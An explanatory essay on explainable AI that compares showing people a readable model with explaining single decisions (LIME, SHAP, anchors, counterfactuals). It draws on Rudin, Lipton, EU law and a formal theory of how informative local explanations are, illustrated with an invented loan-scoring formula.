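# Does Seeing the Whole Model Help People Understand It More Than an Explanation of One Decision?

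## The two kinds of disclosure and how they differ

Banks, courts, hospitals and employers use statistical models to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. A model here is a rule, usually one a computer has learned from past records, that turns the facts of a case into an output such as a score or a yes or no. The people affected by a decision often want to know how the model arrived at it, and so do the doctors, judges and loan officers who work with the outputs. An organisation can show them the model itself, if it is simple enough to follow, or it can keep the model closed and explain only the output they asked about. Researchers in explainable AI disagree about which approach helps people understand more.

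A transparent model is one whose full workings people can see and follow. A black box is a model whose workings the user cannot see or follow. A model can be a black box because its owner keeps it secret or because it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend (Rudin, 2018, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*). A single-decision explanation (most papers say "local") describes why a model gave one output for one case. A whole-model explanation (most papers say "global") describes how a model behaves across all cases.

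### One refused loan

Suppose a bank scores applicants with the formula below and lends to anyone who scores 5 or more.

score = 2 × income (in tens of thousands of pounds) − 3 × missed payments + 1 × years in the job

An applicant earns £30,000, has missed two payments and has spent one year in the job. The score is 6 − 6 + 1 = 1, so the bank refuses.

If the bank hands over the formula, the applicant can check the sum and try out changes. With one fewer missed payment, the score would have been 4, still a refusal, and with none it would have been 7. Either an income of £50,000 or five years in the job would have been just enough to get the loan. The applicant can also work out the result for other people. A neighbour with an income of £50,000, three missed payments and four years in the job scores 10 − 9 + 4 = 5 and gets the loan, despite the worse payment record.

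The bank could instead give a list of contributions: income +6, missed payments −6, years in the job +1. The applicant can then see that the missed payments cancelled out the points from income. An applicant who knows that the score is a plain weighted sum can also recover all three weights by dividing each contribution by their own figure (6 by 3, −6 by 2, 1 by 1). Someone who doesn't know this can't tell whether −6 means three points for each missed payment, a flat penalty for having missed any, or a penalty that applies only to people who are new in their jobs. An applicant with no missed payments would see a 0 for that item and couldn't work out its weight even if they knew the score was a weighted sum.

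A third possibility is a counterfactual, a description of how the facts would have had to differ for the outcome to change, for example, "With no missed payments, you would have scored 7." This is the shortest of the three and the easiest to act on, at least for someone who can still repair their record. But the applicant does not learn that a higher income would also have worked, or that one fewer missed payment would not have changed the refusal.

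### Which models a person can read

The loan formula is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, explain that the sign of a weight gives the direction of an input's influence and the size gives its strength. Sizes are only comparable if the units are. If income were measured in single pounds, its weight of 2 would become 0.0002, but every decision would stay the same. Mumuni and Mumuni also warn about inputs that rise and fall together. If people who have been longer in their jobs also earn more, the formula still gives every applicant's score exactly, but the separate weights are a poor guide to how much each fact matters in practice. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that nobody can follow a prediction when hundreds or thousands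 of inputs contribute to it, even if every weight is visible.

A decision tree sorts cases with a series of questions. For example, it might refuse an applicant who has missed more than one payment and sort the rest by whether their income is below £25,000. Molnar's *Decision trees* explains that the tree splits the training data at cutoff values like these, and each final group, or leaf, predicts the average outcome of the past cases in it. A rule list is a similar kind of model. Rudin prints one that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years of release. Its complete set of rules is to predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences, and to predict no arrest for everyone else.

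Generalized additive models also add up a contribution from each input, but they are more flexible because they replace each fixed weight with a curve. A first missed payment could lower the score by four points and a second by only one. A reader looks at one graph per input, finds the height of each curve for the case being scored, and adds the heights.

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree might be readable alone, but the average is not, and *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) classes random forests as black boxes along with neural networks. The number of trees is only part of the difficulty. *Model Depth as Panacea and Obfuscator*, an online essay, examines a model that adds up about a hundred small trees and attributes most of the difficulty to interaction, meaning that the effect of one input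 depends on the values of others. If each tree tested only one condition, you could combine all hundred into one graph per input, much as in an additive model.

A neural network passes its input through layers of multiplication by learned weights, with a nonlinear step between layers. One prediction can take millions of multiplications. In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar (2025) writes that a human has no chance of following them from input to output.

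Molnar is also strict about which models are entirely interpretable, and would include only very short trees and linear models with very few terms, "if at all". Larger trees fall between these and neural networks. A tree with a thousand leaves is too big to take in, but each case passes through perhaps ten questions, and those ten explain its prediction exactly. In *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules*, Souza, Cicalese and colleagues propose grading trees by the average number of attributes needed to explain a classification. Readability is therefore a matter of degree, and a person can be able to follow each of a model's decisions without being able to understand the model as a whole.

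### Four ways to explain one decision

Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Explaining a complex model requires a simpler substitute. The four best-known methods all produce post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure generates after training. They work mainly by altering the inputs and recording the effect on the output, though some versions also use the model's internals to save computing time.

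LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, first breaks the case into pieces that a person would recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It then makes many copies with some of the pieces missing, runs each copy through the black box and records the outputs. It fits a small linear model to these results, counting copies that resemble the original more heavily and limiting how many pieces the model may use. The linear model's weights are the explanation. For a patient whom a model has diagnosed with flu, the user might see that sneezing and headache counted towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counted against it. The linear model only has to match the black box for cases close to this patient's, and it may be badly wrong for very different ones.

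SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, also produces a list of contributions, but calculates them using the Shapley value, a 1953 formula for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Starting from the model's average output, the program reveals the features of the case one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. When features interact, a feature's effect depends on which ones were revealed before it, so the program averages over all possible orders (or, in practice, over a sample, since the number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature). Molnar's chapter *Shapley Values* gives the example of a flat that a model prices at €300,000 when the average prediction is €310,000. The nearby park adds €30,000, the floor area adds €10,000, the second-floor position adds nothing and a ban on cats subtracts €50,000. These contributions add up to −€10,000,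 the difference between the flat's predicted price and the average.

For a linear model with independent inputs, the calculation simplifies to contribution = weight × (value − average value). Suppose the bank's average applicant earns £40,000, has missed one payment and has been three years in the job, for a score of 8. The refused applicant's SHAP values are then −2 for income, −3 for missed payments and −2 for years in the job. They add up to −7, the difference between the refused applicant's score of 1 and the average applicant's 8. Income contributed +6 in the earlier list but contributes −2 here. Both lists are correct, but the first measures from zero and the second from the average applicant, so a person who sees only the numbers could draw opposite conclusions from the two lists about whether their income helped. Molnar adds that SHAP values do not support claims about changes, such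 as how many points an extra €300 of income would add.

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines an anchor as an if-then rule whose conditions are all true of the case and nearly guarantee the model's output, whatever the other inputs are. An anchor's precision is the share of cases meeting its conditions that get the same output, and the paper requires this to be at least 95 per cent. Its coverage is the share of all cases that meet the conditions. The program starts with an empty rule and tests each condition it could add by sampling cases that satisfy it. It keeps the condition that gives the highest precision, and repeats until the rule is precise enough. For a model of 400 trees that sorted loans into good and bad, one anchor was that a FICO credit score of 649 or lower meant "bad loan". In the invented bank, one rule that always holds is that applicants with an income of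 £30,000 or less, at least two missed payments and under five years in the job are refused. Unlike a list of contributions, an anchor states which cases it covers, so people who don't meet its conditions know that it has no bearing on their case.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, generate a counterfactual by holding the model fixed and searching for the case closest to the real one that gets the desired output. The result depends on how closeness is measured. They suggest dividing the change in each input by that input's typical spread and adding up the results, which tends to produce answers that alter only a few inputs. In one example, they used a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades and looked for the change that would lower one student's slightly above-average prediction to the average.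 With raw distances, the main change was a drop in the student's earlier grade average from 3.1 to 1.5. With rescaled inputs, it was a drop in the entrance exam score from 39 to 34. Since one decision has many valid counterfactuals, they recommend offering several. They note that a counterfactual describes the external facts on which a decision depended, not the model's internal logic.

### Readable or not, whole or single

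People discussing transparency often treat two questions as one. The first is whether a person could read the model, and the second is whether the material shown concerns the whole model or one decision. The answers vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | Whole model on show | One decision on show |
|---|---|---|
| **Model a person can read** | The loan formula; Rudin's three-rule list | The list +6, −6, +1; one case's path through a small tree |
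| **Model a person cannot read** | A surrogate tree that imitates a random forest; a graph of average behaviour | A LIME, SHAP, anchor or counterfactual explanation of a neural network's output |

Two devices are common in the bottom-left cell. The first is a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates a complex one and is shown to the user in its place. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* describes a method in which developers train the black box, collect its predictions on a new set of data, then train a readable model to reproduce those predictions instead of the real outcomes. The surrogate's fidelity is how closely it matches the original. It looks like a transparent model, but the user cannot tell where it departs from the original, and Ribeiro and colleagues give this as a reason for preferring explanations of single predictions. The second device is the partial dependence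 plot, which graphs the model's average output as one input changes. This average can mislead. If a black box penalised missed payments only for people new in their jobs, the plot would show a moderate penalty that no actual applicant faces.

In the top-right cell, a bank uses the simple formula but releases only the list of contributions, so its model is readable but secrecy makes it a black box to customers. Moving along the top row, from formula to list, changes only what people see. Moving from the formula to a LIME explanation of a neural network also changes the model, so a researcher who found that people understood less could not tell whether the cause was the narrower view or the more complicated model.

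### Understanding a decision and understanding a model

There are also two kinds of understanding. Hatherley and colleagues take the distinction from a 2018 survey by Guidotti and others, which separated understanding the logic of a black box as a whole from understanding the reasons for a particular output. The refused applicant who has read the counterfactual correctly understands that the refusal would not have happened without the missed payments. But the same applicant can only guess what would happen to the neighbour. The natural but wrong guess is that the neighbour would also be refused, since three missed payments are worse than two.

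Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of this in *Anchors*. A neural network judged whether sentences were positive or negative, and the LIME explanation for one containing "not bad" gave the word "not" a positive influence. That was accurate for the sentence, but a reader who applied it to "not good" would have predicted the wrong answer. An explanation can also mislead by what it omits. Wachter and colleagues note that if a counterfactual changes a person's race, race affected how the model treated that person, but a counterfactual that leaves race alone is no evidence that race played no part. How far one explanation can narrow down the rest of a model is partly a mathematical question. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows that it depends on how simple the model is known to be.

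Still, a single explanation sometimes reveals a fault in the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it correctly classified 94 per cent of the messages held back for testing. The explanation of one prediction showed that it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. One explanation was enough because the fault was widespread and anyone could recognise it.

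Having the formula also doesn't guarantee that someone understands the decision, because they still have to put in the numbers and do the sum, which is easy with three inputs and tedious with thirty. People also differ in what they need. An applicant who plans to apply again may only want to know why they were refused. A loan officer who has to decide which of forty scores a day to overrule needs to know how the model behaves on cases that nobody has explained.

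## The arguments for opening the model and for explaining the decision

Researchers who call a model "interpretable" may mean that people can read it, or that someone can explain its outputs afterwards. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc interpretability, which concerns what else people can learn from a trained model. Examples of the latter include a written reason for an output, a picture of what influenced it or a set of similar past cases. Lipton adds that if humans count as interpretable, it is in the post-hoc sense. A doctor can give reasons for a diagnosis, but nobody can read the process in the doctor's brain, and the reasons may not match it.

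This scheme has three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model at once and work through every step from input to output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if a person can understand what each input, weight and calculation means. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about it, such as that it will reach a single solution. The invented bank's loan formula is simulatable and decomposable. The third level concerns how the bank arrived at its weights, which few applicants will ask about. Researchers still use the scheme. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models by it and limits the depth of decision trees to keep them simulatable.

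### When a transparent model is hard to follow

Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are inherently interpretable. With enough inputs, rules or branches, any of them could be less transparent than a compact neural network. People can disagree about what counts as a "reasonable" time to work through a model's calculations, but human capacity is so limited that their answers would differ by only a few orders of magnitude.

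Decomposability can fail too. To make a linear model as accurate as a neural network, developers often have to give it complicated combinations of the raw data, and its weights then apply to quantities that no user would recognise. Even a weight on a familiar input can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination could be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

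Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, propose testing whether each model is explainable instead of calling whole families of models explainable. They represent a model as a network of calculation steps and divide it into pieces. Someone must state what each piece does, in terms the audience understands, and support the statement with evidence, such as a derivation or an experiment that removes the piece. The same person must then explain how the pieces combine, again with evidence. A reader who knows that one piece computes a risk from age and another from blood pressure still doesn't know whether the model adds the two risks or multiplies them. A model passes if every piece and every combination can be explained this way. A large regression may fail, and a sparse neural network may pass. PREDICT, a cardiovascular risk model that doctors use in New Zealand, passes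 the test.

The test shows that a complete account of a model is possible, but the account may be long. A reader could understand every part of it and still be unable to predict what the model would do with a new patient.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin's main argument is that an explanation of a black box will sometimes be wrong. If it always matched the black box, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

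Two models can produce the same outputs for different reasons. US courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal record correlate with race in the data, so a score that used only those two factors could have produced the same pattern.

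This is a strong argument against surrogate models, and Rudin defines an explanation as a separate model that should reproduce most of a black box's behaviour. It is weaker against explanations of single decisions, which can be incomplete without being incorrect. For example, "With no missed payments, you would have scored 7" is exactly true of the loan formula, although it describes only a small part of it.

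Rudin accepts incomplete explanations when they come from the model itself. A bank might refuse loans under any of several hundred rules, but a customer with a recent late payment and a high share of late accounts only needs to see the one rule that mentions both. Nothing else in the customer's file could have changed the refusal, so that rule is a complete reason for it.

Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, shares Rudin's premise but draws the opposite conclusion. In a short story by Jorge Luis Borges, mapmakers produce a map as large as the empire it depicts, and later generations find it useless. Demichelis infers that a useful explanation has to contain less than the model, and that hoping for complete transparency is futile. This argument is convincing for a network with millions of weights, but it has little force against Rudin's list for predicting arrests,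 because that whole model is three rules long.

People can learn very little from an incomplete explanation. A saliency map, for example, marks the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output, but it doesn't show how the network used them. Rudin prints two such maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. A viewer who saw only the first might feel that the network had recognised the dog.

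A readable model also lets people see what it leaves out. COMPAS doesn't factor in the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to weigh themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who could read the model would notice the omission. A complete list of inputs would also reveal it, but a counterfactual about one defendant would not.

### Whether simple models predict as well

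Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. This matters because people might reasonably accept understanding a model less well if it were much more accurate. The three-rule list is about as accurate as COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida, although COMPAS uses more than 130 facts about each person. Longer forms are also more likely to contain errors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, independently of one another, about 73 per cent of 130-item forms will contain at least one error. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Reading the models, then finding and correcting faults in the data, brought larger gains. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants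 had to build a black box and then explain it. An additive model that needed no separate explanation won a prize, and black boxes performed no better on the contest's data.

Rudin also suggests why this might be common. The Rashomon set of a dataset is the set of models whose accuracy is close to the best achievable. Since data are finite, many quite different models can be about equally accurate. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. This is a hypothesis, and it doesn't provide a way to find the simple model, which can be very hard to compute.

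Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin believes it would be readable if its owner published it. Matching its accuracy therefore shows that courts could use a simpler model, but not that a simple model can match the best one a computer could learn. The grid and the FICO contest are better evidence, but both involve tabular data. For images, Rudin points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with stored examples, and reports that they are roughly as accurate as the networks they were built from. A user can see which parts matched which examples, but the network's measure of similarity is much harder to inspect than a rule list.

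Leonelli (2026) replies in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that part of this debate is out of date. Rudin wrote for organisations that could choose between a readable model and a black box, but public bodies now use language models to process documents, which a decision tree can't do. Leonelli still shares the objection to post-hoc explanations, because a person who disputes a LIME or SHAP account is disputing an approximation produced by a different procedure.

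The proposed remedy is to have the language model extract facts from the documents and pass them to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by stated probabilities, which makes the actual inference. This makes the model readable again at the point of decision, so someone denied a benefit could dispute a particular link in the diagram. But the language model still translates the documents into variables, and Leonelli describes this translation as the most uncertain component. A claimant could follow the network's reasoning and still not know why the system recorded them as employed.

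### What an affected person wants to do

Wachter and colleagues name three aims for explaining a decision to the person it affects: to help them understand why it was made, to give them grounds for contesting it, and to show them what would bring a better result next time. They argue that counterfactuals can serve all three aims without revealing the model's internal logic.

Wachter and colleagues support this with an idea from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if they would stop believing it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this condition to say that q explains why someone believes p if they would not believe p were q false, whether or not the belief is justified. Suppose a person trusts a colleague only because the colleague is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust, though it is a poor reason for it. Similarly, a counterfactual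 explains an output without implying that the model is sensible or that a higher income makes people repay.

A layperson could make little use of a large model's internals, and companies want to protect trade secrets and stop customers from gaming the system. A counterfactual gives customers true information they can use while revealing little of the model.

Rudin's reply concerns the third aim. A bank could tell a customer to cut their debt by $5,000 and increase their savings by half, or to find a job that pays $500 a week more. Only the customer can judge which is easier, and they may have to try first. Offering several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, only partly solves this. A counterfactual can change more than one input, so the number of possible combinations grows quickly and the bank has to choose which to mention. At the invented bank, the refused applicant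 would have scored exactly 5 with one fewer missed payment and one more year in the job. A list of single changes would leave that combination out, but the applicant could find it in a minute with the formula.

A counterfactual can be true and still not help an applicant contest a decision. Suppose the bank had mistakenly recorded two missed payments for an applicant who had never missed one. A counterfactual about missed payments would expose the error immediately, but "You would have got the loan with an income of £50,000" would be equally true and give no hint of it. The formula would prompt the applicant to ask how many missed payments the bank had recorded, although a copy of their data would do as well. An applicant who wanted to argue that the bank treats people like them worse than others would need to know how the model handles other people's cases, which neither a copy of their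 own data nor one counterfactual would show.

So the three aims call for different amounts of information. A counterfactual is enough for someone who asks why the bank refused them and is satisfied with one change that would have reversed the decision. The case for a counterfactual weakens as the person's questions go beyond their own file.

### Knowing what a system does without knowing how

Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations in medicine, arguing that they can give doctors functional understanding of a model. They do not claim that the explanations reproduce the model's reasoning. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe functional understanding as knowing what a thing is supposed to do without knowing how it does it. A doctor who can predict how a changed test result would alter a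 model's output knows something about cause and effect inside the model, and can decide how much weight to give the output.

Hatherley and colleagues cite two studies that support this defence. In one, post-hoc explanations made people better at predicting how a model's outputs would change. In the other, radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Those who saw saliency maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who had the black box alone, and were more likely to follow the model when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong.

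The radiologists' result is about diagnoses, though, and radiologists can make better diagnoses without understanding the model better. A map might draw a radiologist's attention to part of the lung, which they then judge for themselves. The study also compared a black box with explanations to one without, so it can't show how either would have fared against a readable model.

Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge less favourable findings. Some researchers obtained reassuring saliency maps from untrained networks. Others found that empty explanations produced about as much self-reported trust as real ones. In a third study, people working with a model performed worse with explanations than without them. Hatherley and colleagues answer that human explanations have similar faults. Experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, patients rely on those reasons anyway,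 and it is unclear why a machine should meet a higher standard. They also note that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false.

Lipton draws a warning from the same comparison with people. Admissions officers have said they based decisions on virtues such as "leadership" or "originality" when the real cause was racial or gender discrimination. Developers who reward an algorithm for explanations that people find satisfying may train it to do the same on a much larger scale.

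In an example from Hatherley and colleagues, a manager rejects a proposal and cites the budget, but is really worried about what the change would do to their own job. The lack of money may be a good reason to reject the proposal, but if the staff find the money, the manager will still refuse. Anyone who relied on the stated reason would have predicted the manager's behaviour wrongly. For functional understanding, an explanation therefore has to be faithful at least about what would happen if the facts changed, but it doesn't have to describe how the model works internally.

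Knowing how a very small model works is almost the same as knowing what it does. The loan formula, for example, is the shortest full statement of what the bank will do with every applicant. With a large model, a person can have one kind of knowledge without the other. A doctor who has studied fifty explained predictions might anticipate the next one better than a colleague with a printout of every weight.

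### Understanding a model and understanding the world through it

People often want an explanation to teach them about the world, for example why patients die or why borrowers default. Oh and Jin discuss a distinction between understanding *of* a model, which is knowledge of what the model computes, and understanding *with* a model, which is knowledge of what the model makes predictions about.

Oh and Jin discuss scientists who train an opaque model, explain it with a tool such as SHAP, and treat the explanation as a discovery. Two checks seem to justify this. The model is reliable if its predictions match real outcomes, and the explanation is faithful if it matches the model. Oh and Jin argue that even passing both checks perfectly is not enough. Neither check tests how the outcomes come about, so a model based on the real mechanism and a model based on a useful correlation can pass equally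 well.

Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The prediction was accurate because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A faithful explanation would show that asthma reduced the predicted risk, but a doctor who concluded that asthma protects people from pneumonia, and sent those patients home, would put them in danger.

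Oh and Jin think scientists can use such explanations, together with outside theory or experiments, to form a hypothesis about how something might work and then test it. They also accept that a good track record is enough to justify believing a prediction. They deny only that a track record and a faithful explanation together reveal a mechanism.

Readable models have the same limitation, although the criticism is aimed at opaque ones. Rudin says that the weight a predictive model gives to age or prior offences doesn't reflect a causal relationship, and Merry and colleagues remark that a model can be inherently explainable but wrong. Someone who memorised the three-rule list would understand it completely but learn nothing from it about why people commit crimes.

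The limitation matters less when the model determines the outcome. If a bank lends strictly by formula, a true counterfactual about the formula is also true about the loan. But a hospital's model only predicts whether a patient will live, so changing an input might lower the predicted risk without helping the patient, and might even harm them.

### What European law requires

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) does give people a right to one.

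The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract. The credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed CK as not creditworthy enough. It told CK little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and it invoked trade secrecy for the rest. The information it disclosed suggested that CK's credit standing was very good, which contradicted its assessment.

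An Austrian court ruled that the company had broken the law, and CK went to a second court, in Vienna, to enforce the ruling. An expert whom the Vienna court appointed said that CK should receive four things:

- the personal data that the company had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the formula assigned to CK on each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

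The expert also wanted CK to see a list of scores from the six months before and after, so CK could check that the company had used the formula. This amounted to opening the model.

The Court of Justice of the European Union did not require that. On 27 February 2025 it ruled that a company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. Merely handing over a complex mathematical formula or describing every step in detail doesn't meet this standard. A model's complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The judges added that, for a credit profile like CK's, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual that Wachter and colleagues recommended. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says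 that people should be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

The judgment doesn't entirely favour explaining single decisions. The words "actually applied" are hard to reconcile with an explanation that matches a model's outputs but gives different reasons for them, which was Rudin's complaint about surrogates. The Court of Justice of the European Union objected to *complex* formulas supplied on their own, but it didn't rule out giving people a formula with three terms and a sentence about each. It also didn't accept trade secrecy as an automatic defence. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests in that case.

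The EU's AI Act adds a second right. When an organisation uses a high-risk AI system in a decision about someone, Article 86 lets that person ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring and hiring, and only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Like the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require a readable model.

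A July 2026 amendment to the Act complicated the starting date of Article 86. The EU postponed Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same date in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to keep the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections contain the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. Anyone who invokes Article 86 before December 2027 can therefore expect the organisation to argue that the right doesn't yet cover its system.

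### What a comprehension test could settle

Some of these disputes don't depend on what people understand. Rudin's statement that a perfect explanation would equal the model is a matter of logic, and so is Oh and Jin's argument about mechanisms. Whether machines should meet a higher standard than human experts is a question of values. The claim that simple models predict as well as complex ones is empirical, but researchers can test it without asking anyone to read a model.

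Other claims do imply something about how people would perform if they had to answer questions about a model.

| Claim | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| A readable model informs people better than an explained black box (Rudin) | People with the readable model predict outputs for new cases more accurately. The gap is widest where the explanation departs from the black box. |
| Size can cancel the benefit of transparency (Lipton) | The advantage shrinks as the model grows, even if every weight stays visible. |
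| Counterfactuals serve the affected person (Wachter and colleagues) | People with a few counterfactuals answer questions about their own case about as well as people with the whole model. |
| Post-hoc explanations give functional understanding (Hatherley and colleagues) | People with explanations predict changes in the output better than people who see only outputs. |
| A complex formula alone is not intelligible (Court of Justice of the European Union) | Laypeople with only the formula do worse on questions about their own case than people who learn how different data would have changed the result. |

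Several of these predictions could be true together. If people did best with a readable model, next best with an explained black box and worst with outputs alone, Rudin would be right, and so would Hatherley and colleagues. The predictions conflict most over models that are small enough to print but large enough to be hard to follow.

The choice of questions could also decide which approach does better, because counterfactuals help more with questions about a person's own case and the formula helps more with questions about the neighbour's case. A test also has to mark answers against what the model does, even where the model is wrong about medicine. In the pneumonia example, a doctor who knew that asthma is dangerous would give the wrong answer about the model.

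## What one explanation can reveal about a model, in theory

An explanation of one decision lets a person work out how the model will treat another case only if they already know something about the model. If the refused applicant knows that the score is a weighted sum with no constant term, they can recover the bank's weights from their list of contributions (6/3 = 2, and so on) and calculate that the neighbour scores 5 and gets the loan.

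If the applicant doesn't know this, they can't rule out that the bank subtracts 1.5 times the square of the number of missed payments. Two missed payments would still take off 6 points, so the list would look the same. But the neighbour's three would take off 13.5 points, leaving a score of 10 − 13.5 + 4 = 0.5, and the bank would refuse the loan.

Working out the model's weights from a list of SHAP values takes more background knowledge, because the applicant must also know the average applicant's figures. The applicant then divides each SHAP value by the difference between their own figure and the average, which gives −2/(3 − 4) = 2 for income, −3/(2 − 1) = −3 for missed payments and −2/(1 − 3) = 1 for years in the job.

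Günther and colleagues base a general theory on this dependence on background knowledge. They conjecture that explanations of single decisions can be useful for every case only if the model is already simple, and they prove one version of the conjecture for data in tables.

### Two rounds of elimination

In this theory, the user starts with a class of functions, F, that contains every model they consider possible. F might be "all weighted sums of these three inputs" or "all decision trees that ask at most three questions in a row". The real model, f, is somewhere in F. The user first sees the output for one case, x₀, and discards every function that would have given a different output. Then they see the explanation, E(f, x₀), and discard every function that would have received a different explanation. This leaves two sets, one inside the other:

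F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }

F_explain = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) and E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀) }

Some methods, such as anchors and counterfactuals, can produce several correct explanations of the same output. For these methods, F_explain contains the functions for which the explanation the user received would also be correct.

In the bank example, F_predict contains the infinitely many sets of weights for which 3 × (income weight) + 2 × (missed-payment weight) + 1 × (job weight) = 1. The score could be the number of years in the job, which would give the neighbour 4, or income minus missed payments, which would give the neighbour 2. After the user sees the list of contributions, F_explain contains only the bank's real formula.

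An explanation is *non-trivial* if F_explain is strictly smaller than F_predict, so that the user can discard at least one more function. This requirement is very weak. For example, the gradient lists how steeply the output rises or falls as each input changes. A decision tree's output is constant except where it jumps at a cutoff, so its gradient is almost always zero. A zero gradient lets the user discard the trees with a cutoff at exactly the applicant's income. But moving that cutoff by a tiny amount produces a tree that is still possible and that treats everyone else on any given list of people the same way as the discarded tree, so the user has learned nothing about how the model treats anyone else.

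The second definition deals with this by looking at outputs. Draw n cases at random and call them S. Write F_predict|S for all the combinations of outputs that functions in F_predict could give on those cases, and F_explain|S for the combinations that are still possible after the explanation. The explanation is *informative* for samples of size n if

Pr( F_explain|S is strictly smaller than F_predict|S ) > 0.

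An explanation is informative for a given sample size if there is some chance of drawing a sample on which the user can rule out a combination of outputs that they couldn't rule out before. Otherwise, it is uninformative for that sample size. Günther and colleagues call a method *fully uninformative* for a class if its explanations are uninformative at every sample size, for every function in the class and for practically every case.

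How informative an explanation is therefore depends on what the user already knew, and knowing more doesn't always make it more informative. A gradient is informative if the user knows only that the function is linear, but not if the user also knows that every slope is 1, because all the functions that remain possible then have the same gradient.

Showing someone the whole model narrows the set of possible functions to f alone. An explanation of one decision can therefore never give more information about the model than seeing all of it. It can give at most the same amount, as it does for the applicant who knows that the score is a weighted sum.

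### The same slope at one point

Consider two models with a single input:

f(x) = x

g(x) = x − 2(x − 1)²

At x = 1, f and g both output 1 and have a slope of 1, so a user who receives only the output and gradient for that case can't tell them apart. But at x = 3, f outputs 3 and g outputs 3 − 8 = −5.

A user who knows that the model is linear can rule out g and predict 3 with certainty. Another user might know only a limit on how fast the slope can change. If the slope changes by at most β for each unit of x, then at a distance d the output can differ from the straight-line forecast by at most βd²/2. Günther and colleagues use this inequality in one of their proofs. With β = 0.5, the output at x = 3 must lie between 2 and 4. With β = 4, it could be anywhere from −5 to 11, and g is at the bottom of that range.

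Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are fully uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions and for the class of all polynomials. Limiting the slope doesn't help. Gradients become informative if how fast the slope can change is also limited, or if the polynomials have bounded degree and coefficients.

The proof of the negative result starts with any finite sample of other cases and any function consistent with the output at x₀. With probability 1, none of the sampled cases is exactly x₀, so some small region around x₀ contains none of them. Inside that region, we can change the function to have the slope the user was told and still join smoothly to the rest. The new function fits the explanation and gives the same outputs as the old one on the whole sample. Since this works for every such function and sample, the explanation doesn't rule out any combination of outputs.

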